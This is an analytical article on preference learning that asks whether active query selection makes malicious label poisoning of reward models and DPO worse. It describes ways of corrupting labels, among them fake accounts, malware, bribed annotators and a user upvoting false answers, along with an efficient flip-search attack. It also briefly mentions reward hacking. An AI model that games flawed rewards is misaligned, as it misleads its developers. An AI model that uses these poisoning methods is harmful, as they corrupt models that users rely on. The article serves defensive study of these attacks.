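# Active query selection and malicious labels in preference learning

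## How do models learn from comparisons, and who could corrupt the labels?

Preference learning trains an AI system on human judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. For a chatbot, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the one they prefer. The two responses are a preference pair, and the annotator's choice is the pair's label.

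Some labels come from hired workers. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it uses crowd workers from data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Providers also collect labels from ordinary users, who upvote or downvote the responses they get, according to *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025).

Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that one comparison yields at most one bit of information, and learning a good model may take thousands of comparisons. One remedy is active selection, in which a program uses the current model to compute which pairs would be most useful to label next, and people label those. But if the model then learns more from each honest label, dishonest labels might also have a larger effect on it.

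### Rewards, margins and labels

The usual starting point is a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a reward, one number for how good the response is as an answer to its prompt. The margin of a pair is the reward of response A minus the reward of response B, and

P(A preferred to B) = σ(margin), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability is 0.50 at a margin of 0, 0.73 at 1, and 0.95 at 3. The true margin reflects the annotators' average view, and nobody observes it directly. The predicted margin is the one the trained model computes. A near-tie is a pair whose true margin is close to zero, so honest annotators split almost evenly.

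Training fits the predicted margins to the labels by minimising the log loss. For one pair, the loss is −log σ(m), where m is the predicted margin in favour of the response the annotator chose. If the predicted margin is 3 in favour of one response, the loss is 0.05 when the annotator chooses that response and 3.05 when the annotator chooses the other. If the model predicts a tie, the loss is 0.69 for either label.

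Annotators often disagree. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between labellers at 60 to 75 per cent. For illustration, if every pair in a dataset had the same true margin, those rates would correspond to margins of roughly 1 and 1.8, and about 15 to 28 per cent of labels would contradict the majority view and look wrong, even if every annotator were honest.

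Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the labels to build a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe, in which developers fine-tune a language model on good example answers, sample pairs of responses from it and collect labels. The reward model often starts as a copy of that language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it to the comparisons using the log loss, and it can then score any response. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximise this score minus a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting from where it started. The penalty is needed partly because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data. This protection is imperfect, and *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty,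 notes the known problem of reward hacking, in which the language model overoptimises flawed rewards.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the need for a separate reward model. The exact solution to the penalised objective multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio of the response's new probability to its original one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the margin, and the remainder goes into the log loss. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In both RLHF and DPO, the label sets the sign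 of the margin in the loss, and a false label does damage by reversing that sign.

### How active selection works

The loop begins with a pool of unlabelled pairs. Melo and colleagues fill theirs by sampling responses from a language model, often several for the same prompt. They then train a preference model on the few labels they already have. This model is an ensemble of several small networks on top of one frozen language model, and they use the spread of its predictions to estimate how much it has yet to learn. A program then scores every pair in the pool and sends the best-scoring pairs to people as a batch of queries. The developers add the answers to the training set and retrain the model, which changes every score, and the next round starts.

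Zhou and Biyik run the same cycle one query at a time on simulated control tasks, where people or a stand-in program compare two stretches of behaviour. Their random baseline differs only in that it draws the next query from the pool without computing a score, which makes it the natural comparison for any claim about active selection. There are many pairs to choose from, because N recorded behaviours yield N(N−1)/2 of them. A thousand recordings give 499,500 pairs, and a labelling budget covers only a small fraction of these.

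Later queries depend on earlier labels, so an attacker's false label can alter both the model and the questions that people get next. But frequent retraining of a large language model is prohibitively expensive, as Melo and colleagues note, so annotators work through batches in parallel, and a false label affects which queries are selected only after the next retraining.

### Disagreement and ignorance

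Most selection scores measure some form of uncertainty, and a prediction of 50 per cent can reflect either randomness in the outcome or a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* with a coin flip and a vocabulary question. Nobody can say whether a fair coin will land heads or tails. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the process and more information does not remove it. Someone who doesn't know Swahili also cannot say whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but this uncertainty is epistemic. It comes from ignorance, so more information, such as a dictionary entry, removes it.

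A model can be uncertain about a preference because people disagree or because it has seen few labels on similar pairs. When people are almost evenly split, a thousand more labels will measure the split precisely but leave the next annotator's answer as unpredictable as before. More labels help in the second case.

*RewardUQ* gives the standard equation for the split. A label's unpredictability, in bits, equals the information the label would give about the model's parameters (the epistemic part) plus the unpredictability that would remain if the parameters were known (the aleatoric part). If every member of an ensemble predicts 0.5, the label's unpredictability is one bit, all of it from human disagreement. If half the members predict 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the average prediction is still 0.5 and the total is still one bit, but about 0.71 of that bit comes from uncertainty about the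 parameters. A score computed from the average prediction alone is the same for both ensembles, while one computed from the information gain is zero for the first and high for the second. The choice of score therefore strongly affects whether near-ties reach the annotators.

The boundary is less fixed than the equation suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that it depends on how the inputs are described, because a new feature can make apparently random outcomes predictable. With preference labels, the annotator's identity might be such a feature.

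### The attacker

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker could corrupt labels by creating fake accounts, infecting a user's device with malware that answers on the user's behalf, signing up as a crowd worker, or paying existing annotators. Each method takes money or effort, so Wu and colleagues limit the attacker to a fixed number of labels. The attacker changes which response is marked as preferred, without altering the responses themselves. The aim is usually specific, such as promoting a product or a harmful kind of response, or demoting a competitor. Because preferences are subjective, reviewers have no correct answers to check labels against, and a strange label may simply reflect an annotator's unusual tastes.

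The attacker can be an ordinary user. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, a user asks the model to flip a coin and reply with either a true statement or a false one, then upvotes the false one. This user controls the prompt as well as the label. A simpler attack needs only labels, with a minority of annotators or accounts answering falsely on some of the queries they receive. A malicious label is one that an attacker chooses in order to change what the model learns. Studies of unreliable preference data have more often assumed random errors, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), and random errors do not all push the model in the same direction.

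Theorists measure the attacker's resources either as a number of false labels or as a share of all labels. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) and *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) allow at most C false labels, however long the learning goes on. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) allows attackers to corrupt a fixed fraction of the sample.

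Active selection is meant to need fewer labels, so it matters whether an attacker controls a fixed number of labels or a fixed share of the annotators. Suppose a given accuracy takes 10,000 labels under random selection and 5,000 under active selection. An attacker with 100 fake answers makes up 1 per cent of the larger dataset and 2 per cent of the smaller. An attacker who controls 1 per cent of the annotators contributes 100 false labels to the larger dataset and 50 to the smaller. These differences come from the size of the dataset and not from which pairs the selector picks, so a clean test of selection has to compare datasets of equal size. The share of false labels may also not be the right measure of the threat. Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Souly and colleagues that the success of poisoning depends on the absolute number of bad examples, not on their proportion of the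 training corpus.

A flipped label is the reverse of what the honest annotator gave. The attacker in Di and colleagues' work sees the pair and the true answer, then decides whether to reverse it. A fake account has no honest answer to reverse, so it submits whichever label it chooses. On a near-tie, an honest annotator would have given that same label about half the time, so 100 chosen labels change only about 50 answers. At a margin of 3, 100 chosen labels that go against the majority change about 95. An experiment that gives the attacker 100 flips on near-ties therefore lets it change roughly twice as many answers as 100 fake labels would.

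Attackers also differ in when they choose their corruption: an oblivious attacker does so before the data exist, and an adaptive one looks at the data first. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) noted that nobody had systematically compared the two. Blanc and Valiant then proved them equivalent for independently drawn data, provided the learner can collect a polynomially larger sample. The learner trains on a random part of that sample, which reduces the advantage of having seen the data. The required sample size limits the result's practical use. For an attacker who can only flip labels, it grows with the fourth power of the original, so 1,000 useful labels would require roughly a trillion, ignoring constants. The theorem also doesn't cover active selection, whose queries are not independent draws. Annotators have to see a pair to judge it, so even a crude attacker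 on a labelling platform adapts to some degree.

### The amplification claim

The strongest form of the claim is that, given the same pool, number of labels and attacker, each malicious label does more harm under active selection than under random selection, whatever score the selector uses. The argument is that the options in each selected pair are closely matched, so a malicious label can pass for an honest opinion; that the pairs are influential, so the label changes the model a lot; and that the labels are hard to check. The damage then compounds because the corrupted model supplies the scores for the next round.

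The amplification factor measures this by dividing the harm per malicious label under active selection by the harm per malicious label under random selection, where harm is the performance lost relative to the same procedure without an attack. If 50 malicious labels lower accuracy by 4 points under active selection and by 2 points under random selection, the factor is 2. The claim requires a factor above 1, and a factor below 1 would mean that active selection protects the model.

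*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents an active pipeline for collecting preference data, gives a milder warning that the pipeline "may amplify biases in prompts, annotators, or judges". The paper likens the pipeline to other preference-based methods in this respect, so the warning is not evidence that active selection itself makes the bias worse.

For the strong claim to hold, several things have to be true at once:

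1. The selector does pick near-ties. A selector that targets the model's ignorance may well pick pairs on which people largely agree.
2. Per-label influence, the change in the trained model when one label is reversed, is larger on the selected pairs, and the change serves the attacker's aim. Closeness alone does not guarantee this: in a simplified form of DPO, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tie the immediate effect of a flip to how different the features of the two responses are.
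3. False labels on the selected pairs escape review at least as often as false labels elsewhere.
4. Exposure, the share of queries that fall on pairs the attacker can or wants to corrupt, does not drop. Someone who wants to promote a brand of car gains nothing from a run of queries about cookery.
5. Early damage outlasts the honest labels that follow, including any that the selector requests because the false label has left the model uncertain.

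Some of these conditions conflict. A false label is harder to detect when two responses are almost equally good, but the attacker's chosen label then differs from the honest one only about half the time, and a model that misorders the pair loses very little. Serious harm requires the error to spread to pairs where one response is clearly better.

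## Which pairs do active selectors choose?

Most selection scores combine the predicted margin, m, with w, the half-width of a confidence interval around it. The current model supplies both for every pair in the pool, and the true margin probably lies between m − w and m + w. An m near zero means a predicted tie, and a large w means that the labels so far provide little information about the pair. Some rules favour a small m, others a large w, and others a large m, so only some of them select near-ties for annotators.

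### Entropy and Fisher information

The rule that most directly targets near-ties is uncertainty sampling, which picks the pair with the smallest |m|. This is the same as picking the label with the highest predictive entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p = σ(m).

The entropy is 1 bit at a predicted tie, 0.84 at a margin of 1 and 0.28 at a margin of 3. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, ran this rule on 100 artificial pairs whose true margins they knew. Sixty pairs had margins between 0.61 and 1.00, and the other 40 between about 0.045 and 0.09. The rule concentrated its queries on the 40 close pairs. Zhao and Jun had built those pairs to share one main direction in feature space, so the model learned little from the labels about the other directions.

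Closeness also enters a score through Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of labels determines the model's parameters. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, taken from the last layer of the reward model. Let x be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses and θ the vector of weights, so that m = θᵀx. One label then adds

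σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) · x xᵀ

to the Fisher information matrix. The factor σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) is the variance of the label. It is 0.25 at a tie, 0.20 at a margin of 1 and 0.045 at a margin of 3, so for the same x a tie is worth more than five times as much as a pair with a margin of 3. Shen and colleagues compare the second case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

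But x varies between pairs. When two responses are almost identical, x is close to zero, so they tie and a label on them adds almost nothing. If responses differed in only one feature, the information would be proportional to m²σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is zero at a tie and peaks at a margin of 2.4, where 92 per cent of annotators would agree. With many features, a tie can still score highly if the two responses differ a lot in ways that cancel out, such as an accurate but rude answer and a polite but vague one. The effect of x explains why Shen and colleagues recommend pairs with moderate reward differences, even though the variance factor is largest at a tie. The conference version of their work, *Active Reward Modeling*, describes the ideal pairs as neither too obvious nor too subtle.

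Their preferred rule is D-optimal design, which picks the batch with the largest determinant of the Fisher information matrix. Maximising this determinant minimises the volume of the confidence region around θ. Adding one pair to the existing labels multiplies the determinant by 1 + σ(m)(1 − σ(m))k, where k is proportional to w², so the rule favours pairs that are close and poorly known. A simpler version omits the variance factor σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) and uses only the features, so the predicted margin doesn't affect which pairs it picks.

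Shen and colleagues also plotted each rule's choices on a toy problem in which responses are points on a plane and the reward has two peaks. In each round they drew 1,000 random points and had each rule select 200 comparisons. Entropy sampling mostly paired points with similar rewards. D-optimal design spread its comparisons more widely and often compared many points with the same anchor.

### Widths and disagreement

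G-optimal design minimises the largest w in the pool, and its greedy version selects the pair with the widest current interval, whether that interval is centred on 0 or on 4. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a whole language model trained with DPO. It replaces x with the difference between the gradients of the two responses' implicit rewards, and it discounts directions that earlier selections already cover. It also scales the gradients to equal length, because longer texts tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short ones. Near-duplicates score low because their gradients almost coincide, but ties between responses that differ in substance are neither favoured nor penalised, because the score does not include the margin.

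A selection score can favor close pairs even when its purpose is pure exploration. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tests a rule called InfoMax, which picks the pair with the widest range of plausible preference probabilities, σ(m + w) − σ(m − w), where m is the predicted margin and w is the uncertainty about it. Among pairs with the same w, InfoMax picks the closest, because σ is steepest at zero, so the same uncertainty about the margin produces more uncertainty about the probability when m is near zero. With w = 1, the range is 0.46 at a predicted tie and 0.10 at a predicted margin of 3.

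Information gain, the epistemic part of a label's unpredictability, is high only when the members of an ensemble disagree. If some members confidently predict that one response will win and the rest confidently predict the other, their average can be a tie, but annotators will largely agree if either group is right. A selector based on information gain can therefore choose pairs whose predicted margin is near zero but whose true margin is 3 or more.

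Melo and colleagues found that information gain alone selects redundant pairs, because the scores stay fixed while the program fills a batch and similar pairs all score highly together. Their rule, BAL-PM, adds a weighted bonus for unusual prompts:

log D − ψ(n + 1)/d.

D grows with the distance from a prompt to its neighbours in the pool, and n is the number of nearby prompts already selected. d is the number of dimensions in the feature space, and ψ is the digamma function, which rises roughly like a logarithm. Each selection raises n for the prompts around it, so the next pick tends to be farther from them. The bonus depends only on the prompt, so it is the same whether the two responses are closely matched or one is clearly better.

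### Zhao and Jun's design

Zhao and Jun make the most explicit case for labelling near-ties. They judge a reward model by whether it gets the sign of the margin right for every pair in the pool, and they argue that the widths of confidence intervals are a poor guide to this goal. In their example of four pairs, a width-based rule would start with pairs 1 and 4, which have the widest intervals. But the interval for pair 1 lies entirely above zero, so it is already clear which response is better, and further labels would only refine the estimate of how much better it is. Zhao and Jun would label pair 2 before pair 1 because its interval, though narrower, contains zero, so its sign is still in doubt.

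To turn this into a design, they first suppose that the true margins m* are known and ask how to divide the labels. Let λ be the share of labels that each pair receives and H(λ) the average Fisher information those shares produce. After t labels, the error in a pair's predicted margin is, with high probability, at most a constant times

√(xᵀH(λ)⁻¹x) · √(log(t/δ)) / √t,

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The predicted sign is correct if this error is smaller than |m*|. The pair with the largest ratio of uncertainty to margin is the last to meet the condition, so the best shares are those that make the largest ratio as small as possible:

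λ* = arg min over λ of the maximum over pairs of √(xᵀH(λ)⁻¹x) / |m*|.

G-optimal design has the same numerator, apart from the variance weights, but lacks the denominator that draws labels towards near-ties. Halving a pair's margin doubles its ratio, and because uncertainty falls only with the square root of the number of labels, about four times as many labels are needed to offset this. In Zhao and Jun's analysis of pairs that share no features, the number of labels a pair needs is proportional to 1 / (σ(m*)(1 − σ(m*)) m*²). By this formula, a pair with a margin of 0.1 needs about 79 times as many labels as one with a margin of 1.

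Zhao and Jun give the intuition that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and so the most informative to query. The formula suggests instead that near-ties need many labels because each label gives so little information about which response is better. At a margin of 0.1, honest annotators choose the better response only 52.5 per cent of the time. When pairs share features, a label on a different pair may narrow a near-tie's interval more than a label on the near-tie itself, and the design can assign labels to that pair.

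The true margins are unknown, so the full algorithm estimates them in rounds. It starts with a G-optimal warm-up, then keeps a list of pairs whose margin has an uncertain sign. In each round it chooses labels to narrow the intervals for those pairs, refits the model and removes every pair whose predicted margin exceeds a threshold. The threshold then halves, so the list shrinks towards the closest pairs. Finally, the algorithm collects new labels on every pair it has queried and fits the final model to those alone, because its confidence bound assumes that the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels used in the fit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes valid uncertainty estimates for adaptively collected comparisons as largely an open problem.

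Zhao and Jun also propose a greedy rule that labels the pair with the largest w − |m|. This is the amount by which the interval must shrink before it excludes zero, and a negative value means the sign is settled. To compare it with a width rule, they analyse d unrelated pairs, all with a margin of 1 except for one with a small margin ε. Ignoring logarithms, the width rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels to settle every sign, while the greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200. The width rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so the near-tie receives about 1 per cent of them, compared with about half under the greedy rule.

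Both results depend on the goal. Zhao and Jun count a wrong sign on a near-tie as a full error, although choosing the slightly worse of two almost equal responses makes very little difference to a user. They also assume that no pair is an exact tie, since no number of labels could determine the sign of a tie.

### Rules that look for large gaps

Other selectors do the opposite. APL, a two-stage rule from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, then generates two responses to each and keeps the pairs with the largest |m|, computed from DPO's implicit reward. This entropy is over the responses the model might write, so it measures how varied the answers are, not how evenly annotators would split. Shen and colleagues attribute the label-entropy rule to the same paper, so readers could easily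 mistake APL for a method that seeks ties.

Muldrew and colleagues want to find pairs on which the model is confidently wrong. DPO weights each update by σ(−m) when the label agrees with the prediction and by σ(m) when it disagrees, where m is the size of the predicted margin. At a margin of 3 these weights are 0.05 and 0.95, and at a predicted tie both are 0.5. Muldrew and colleagues expect the model to be wrong often early in training, but the weights alone favor large-margin pairs over ties only if the labels contradict the predictions more than half the time. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two-stage rule and found almost no gain over random selection.

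*ActiveUltraFeedback* introduces two rules for choosing pairs with large quality gaps, on the hypothesis that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest |m| + w, which is the largest gap plausible under the model. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts |m| instead of adding it. The second rule in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, double reversed Thompson sampling, randomly draws two reward functions that are plausible under the model, then pairs the best response under one with the worst under the other. Large gaps are easy to find in this pipeline because 30 language models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answer every prompt.

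The same paper tests two older methods that produce close pairs as a by-product. Double Thompson sampling also draws two random reward functions, but it takes the best response under each. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the highest worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the response against which that chance is lowest. Both methods are designed to identify the best response, so they tend to compare two strong candidates. The resulting datasets lacked the quality gaps that the pipeline's developers consider necessary for learning.

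### Four pairs, seven scores

The table applies these scores to four invented pairs. Pair A is a predicted tie with a narrow interval, and pair B has a fairly small predicted margin and a wide interval. Pair C has a large predicted margin and a very wide interval, and pair D has the largest predicted margin. The information gain score uses an ensemble of two members, which predict margins of m − w and m + w.

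| Score | A: m = 0.1, w = 0.2 | B: m = 0.5, w = 1.5 | C: m = 3, w = 2.5 | D: m = 4, w = 1 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy, in bits | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.13 | A |
| Interval width, w | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | C |
| D-optimal, σ(m)(1 − σ(m))w² | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.02 | B |
| Information gain, in bits | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.01 | B |
| Greedy sign rule, w − m | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −3.0 | B |
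| APL's second stage, m | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | D |
| DeltaUCB, m + w | 0.3 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | C |

Only entropy selects the tie whose margin the model already estimates precisely. Three quite different scores select pair B, whose true margin could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 2. Pair B may be a near-tie or a pair on which 88 per cent of annotators agree.

### Predicted ties and true ties

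The selector uses the predicted margin, but how annotators split depends on the true margin. The two differ most at the start. DPO computes rewards from how far each response's probability has moved from its original value, so before training every predicted margin is zero, even between a correct answer and gibberish. An entropy score is then the same for all pairs, and APL's margin filter cannot rank them.

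A few rounds of labels only partly correct this. A pair is a near-tie here if its true margin is within 0.5 of zero, so that at most 62 per cent of annotators favour the better response. If the true margins of predicted ties are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5, only 26 per cent of the predicted ties are near-ties. If better training reduces the standard deviation to 0.25, 95 per cent are near-ties.

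The opposite error affects rules that seek large gaps. A program that picks the largest predicted margins from thousands of pairs also tends to pick pairs whose margins the model has overestimated, some of which may be near-ties. Taking w into account helps only if w is accurate, and Zhou and Biyik describe good uncertainty estimates for large reward models as a key remaining challenge. Even uncertainty sampling may therefore send annotators many clear-cut pairs in its first rounds, and send mostly true near-ties only after the model's predictions become accurate.

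## How far does one false label move the model?

When an attacker reverses one label, the gradient of the training loss changes, and retraining moves the model until the gradient is zero again. The change in the gradient is no larger for a near-tie than for a pair with a clear winner. The distance the model moves still varies between pairs, because it also depends on the other labels in the dataset.

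### The change in the gradient

Yang, Xu and Lai proved the result about gradients in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (May 2026). They study log-linear DPO, where the probability of a response is proportional to e^(θᵀψ). Here ψ is a fixed vector of features describing the prompt and response, and training adjusts the weights θ. The predicted margin is m = β(θ − θ₀)ᵀx, where x is again the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses and θ₀ holds the weights before training.

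Let y be 1 if the annotator chose the first response and −1 if the annotator chose the second. The log loss for the pair is −log σ(ym), and its gradient is −yβσ(−ym)x. Reversing the label changes the sign of y, so the gradient becomes yβσ(ym)x. The difference between the two is

yβ[σ(ym) + σ(−ym)]x = yβx,

because σ(t) and σ(−t) always add up to 1. The margin cancels, so the shift is the same whatever the model currently predicts.

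The table gives the sizes of these gradients in units of βx, for pairs whose predicted margin equals the true one.

| Margin | Label for the better response | Label for the worse response | Change from one flip | Average change from one chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The last column is for an attacker who uses a fake account and always picks the worse response. When the two responses tie, an honest label would be a coin toss, so the attacker's label has half the expected effect of a flip.

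The effect of a flipped label still depends on the size of x. A flip changes almost nothing when the two responses are nearly identical, but it has its full effect when they have large differences that cancel out and leave them tied.

### Combining flips

Because each shift is fixed, the effects of several flips on the gradient add up. Yang, Xu and Lai use this to design an attack. The attacker picks target weights, computes the gradient g of the clean loss at those weights, and looks for flips whose shifts sum to −g. With those flips, the gradient at the target is zero, and because the regularised loss has only one minimum, training ends there. If every feature vector has length at most 1, each shift has length at most 2β, so the attack needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips.

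Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, but a greedy search can work well. It repeatedly picks the pair whose shift best aligns with what remains of the target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* reports a test of this search on 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with a target built from seven flips. The search found all seven in about 0.14 milliseconds. This shows that an attacker can find such a set quickly, but not how few flips a target of the attacker's own choosing would need.

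The combined effect of many flipped labels depends on the directions in which they shift the weights. A hundred shifts of equal length add up to 100 times that length if they all point the same way, but only 10 times if they are at right angles to one another. An attacker therefore benefits from a dataset with many similar pairs, though the honest labels among those pairs limit how far the weights move.

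### From the gradient to the weights

At the trained weights, the total gradient is zero. A flip adds yβx to it, and the weights must move by some amount δ to bring it back to zero. For small moves, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the curvature of the loss, meaning its matrix of second derivatives. Setting Hδ + yβx = 0 gives

δ ≈ −yβH⁻¹x.

With β = 1 and the sign left out, this is H⁻¹x. The same formula holds for a reward model that is linear in its features, which has no β. Without a regulariser, H is the sum of σ(m)(1 − σ(m))xxᵀ over the labelled pairs. This is the Fisher information matrix, whose determinant D-optimal design maximises. In DPO, the gradient shift scales with β and the curvature with β², so without a regulariser the fitted margins move just as far when β is smaller.

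A flip on a pair with feature difference x changes the predicted margin of any other pair, with feature difference v, by about vᵀH⁻¹x. The same matrix H⁻¹ determines the model's uncertainty, since the half-width of the confidence interval for that other pair is proportional to √(vᵀH⁻¹v). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change in its margin is at most

√(vᵀH⁻¹v) · √(xᵀH⁻¹x).

A selector that narrows all the intervals with a given number of labels therefore also lowers the limit on the effect of one flipped label. This counts against the amplification claim when the two datasets are the same size.

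The inverse also mixes features. If longer responses in a dataset are usually better, a flip that raises the weight on length tends to lower the weight on quality, because the two weights partly explain the same labels. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) added pairs of equally good responses to log-linear models to reduce reliance on irrelevant features, but because of this refitting, some pairs increased that reliance. The first-order formula predicted these cases correctly. Across all the pairs they tested one at a time, it had a relative error of 4.2 per cent and got the direction of the effect right 99.8 per cent of the time.

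### A hundred votes on one pair

The simplest case has one pair, 100 votes and one weight, which is the margin. The fitted margin is the log-odds of the vote, log(wins/losses), and H is 100p(1 − p), where p is the winner's share of the votes.

If the vote is 53 to 47, the log-odds are 0.12. One flip makes the vote 52 to 48 and lowers the log-odds to 0.08, a change of 0.04. Three flips produce an exact tie, and the fourth reverses the verdict. If the vote is 95 to 5, the log-odds are 2.94, and one flip lowers them to 2.75, a change of 0.19. That change is almost five times as large, but reversing the verdict takes 46 flips.

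A false label therefore changes the winner most easily in a near-tie, but it moves the estimated reward more when one option is far ahead. Each flip moves the winner's share by one percentage point in both cases, but the same change in probability is a larger change in log-odds close to 0 or 1. Neither flip does much harm by itself, since the 95-to-5 winner stays far ahead and misordering two nearly equal options matters little.

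In real voting data, a few votes can decide which of two closely ranked models comes first, and those votes may compare other pairs of models. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, studied 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two language models. They fitted a Bradley–Terry score to each model and searched for the votes that most influenced the ranking. Removing just two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing a random 1 per cent of the votes, about 575, left the leader unchanged in 77 of 100 trials.

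Both votes recorded losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th, and neither compared the two leaders. The gradient formula helps explain why such votes matter. Removing a vote removes its gradient, which in units of x is close to 1 for a big upset but only 0.5 for a vote between equals. Removing a big upset therefore has almost as much influence as flipping a label, and it affects the favourite's score in every other comparison.

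### Why average leverage does not depend on the selector

Leverage describes how strongly the fitted value of a pair depends on that pair's own label. For logistic models it is

h = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) · xᵀH⁻¹x.

Flipping a label changes its own pair's margin by about xᵀH⁻¹x, and the factor in front converts this into a change in probability. At a leverage of 0.01, flipping the label therefore changes the pair's predicted probability by about one percentage point, as in the 100-vote example.

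*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) uses leverage to estimate how easily an outsider could tell that an example was in the training data. In linear regression, the model's error on a training point is 1 − h times the error it would make if trained without that point, where h is the point's leverage. With a leverage of 0.1, training on the point removes 10 per cent of the error.

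Leverages have a fixed total. Without a regulariser, summing over all n labels gives

Σh = trace(H⁻¹ · Σσ(m)(1 − σ(m))xxᵀ) = trace(H⁻¹H) = d,

where d is the number of weights. The average leverage is therefore d/n. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, gives the corresponding proof for linear regression. The proof does not depend on how anyone chose the pairs, provided that they cover all d directions in feature space. A regulariser brings the total below d.

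With 50 features, for example, the average leverage is 0.005 for 10,000 labels and 0.01 for 5,000. If active selection lets developers stop at 5,000 labels, the average flip has twice as much effect on its own pair, but a random sample of 5,000 would have the same average leverage.

Selecting close pairs reduces the effect of a false label when that effect is measured in margins. The change in a pair's own margin is h/(σ(m)(1 − σ(m))), and the denominator is at most 0.25, so the average change is at least 4d/n. The average is 4d/n if every labelled pair is a predicted tie, and about 22d/n if every pair has a predicted margin of 3. Uncertainty sampling picks the pairs with the smallest predicted margins, so it tends to keep the average near its minimum.

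### Uneven leverage

Average leverage can hide large differences between labels. Suppose a model has two features, quality and length, and 100 labelled pairs that each differ in only one of them. If 90 pairs differ in quality and 10 in length, and the pairs in each group are otherwise alike, each label has a leverage of about 0.011 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. If the split is 50 to 50, every label has a leverage of 0.02. The total is 2 in both cases, so an attacker who corrupts labels at random gets the same average leverage from either dataset. An attacker who can choose which labels to corrupt gains much more from the uneven dataset by targeting the 10 length pairs.

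Random selection tends to produce this kind of imbalance when some features are rare in the pool. D-optimal design removes it. Kiefer and Wolfowitz showed in 1960 that the D-optimal shares of labels also minimise the largest value of xᵀM⁻¹x in the pool, where M is the average of xxᵀ over the labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) restates this theorem. The minimum is d, and every pair that receives labels has this value, as *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) explains for designs of this type. In a linear model, every label then has a leverage of d/n, so no label is a better target than any other.

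Preference models are logistic, which weakens the result in practice. Leverages are equal only if the design includes the factor σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which depends on margins that nobody knows in advance. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build their confidence sets without the factor because the matrix then takes less computation to update. Including the factor equalizes only the changes in probability, and the changes in margin can still be much larger for lopsided pairs. *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* (2022) notes that xᵀH⁻¹x can be far larger in logistic models than its value of d in linear ones.

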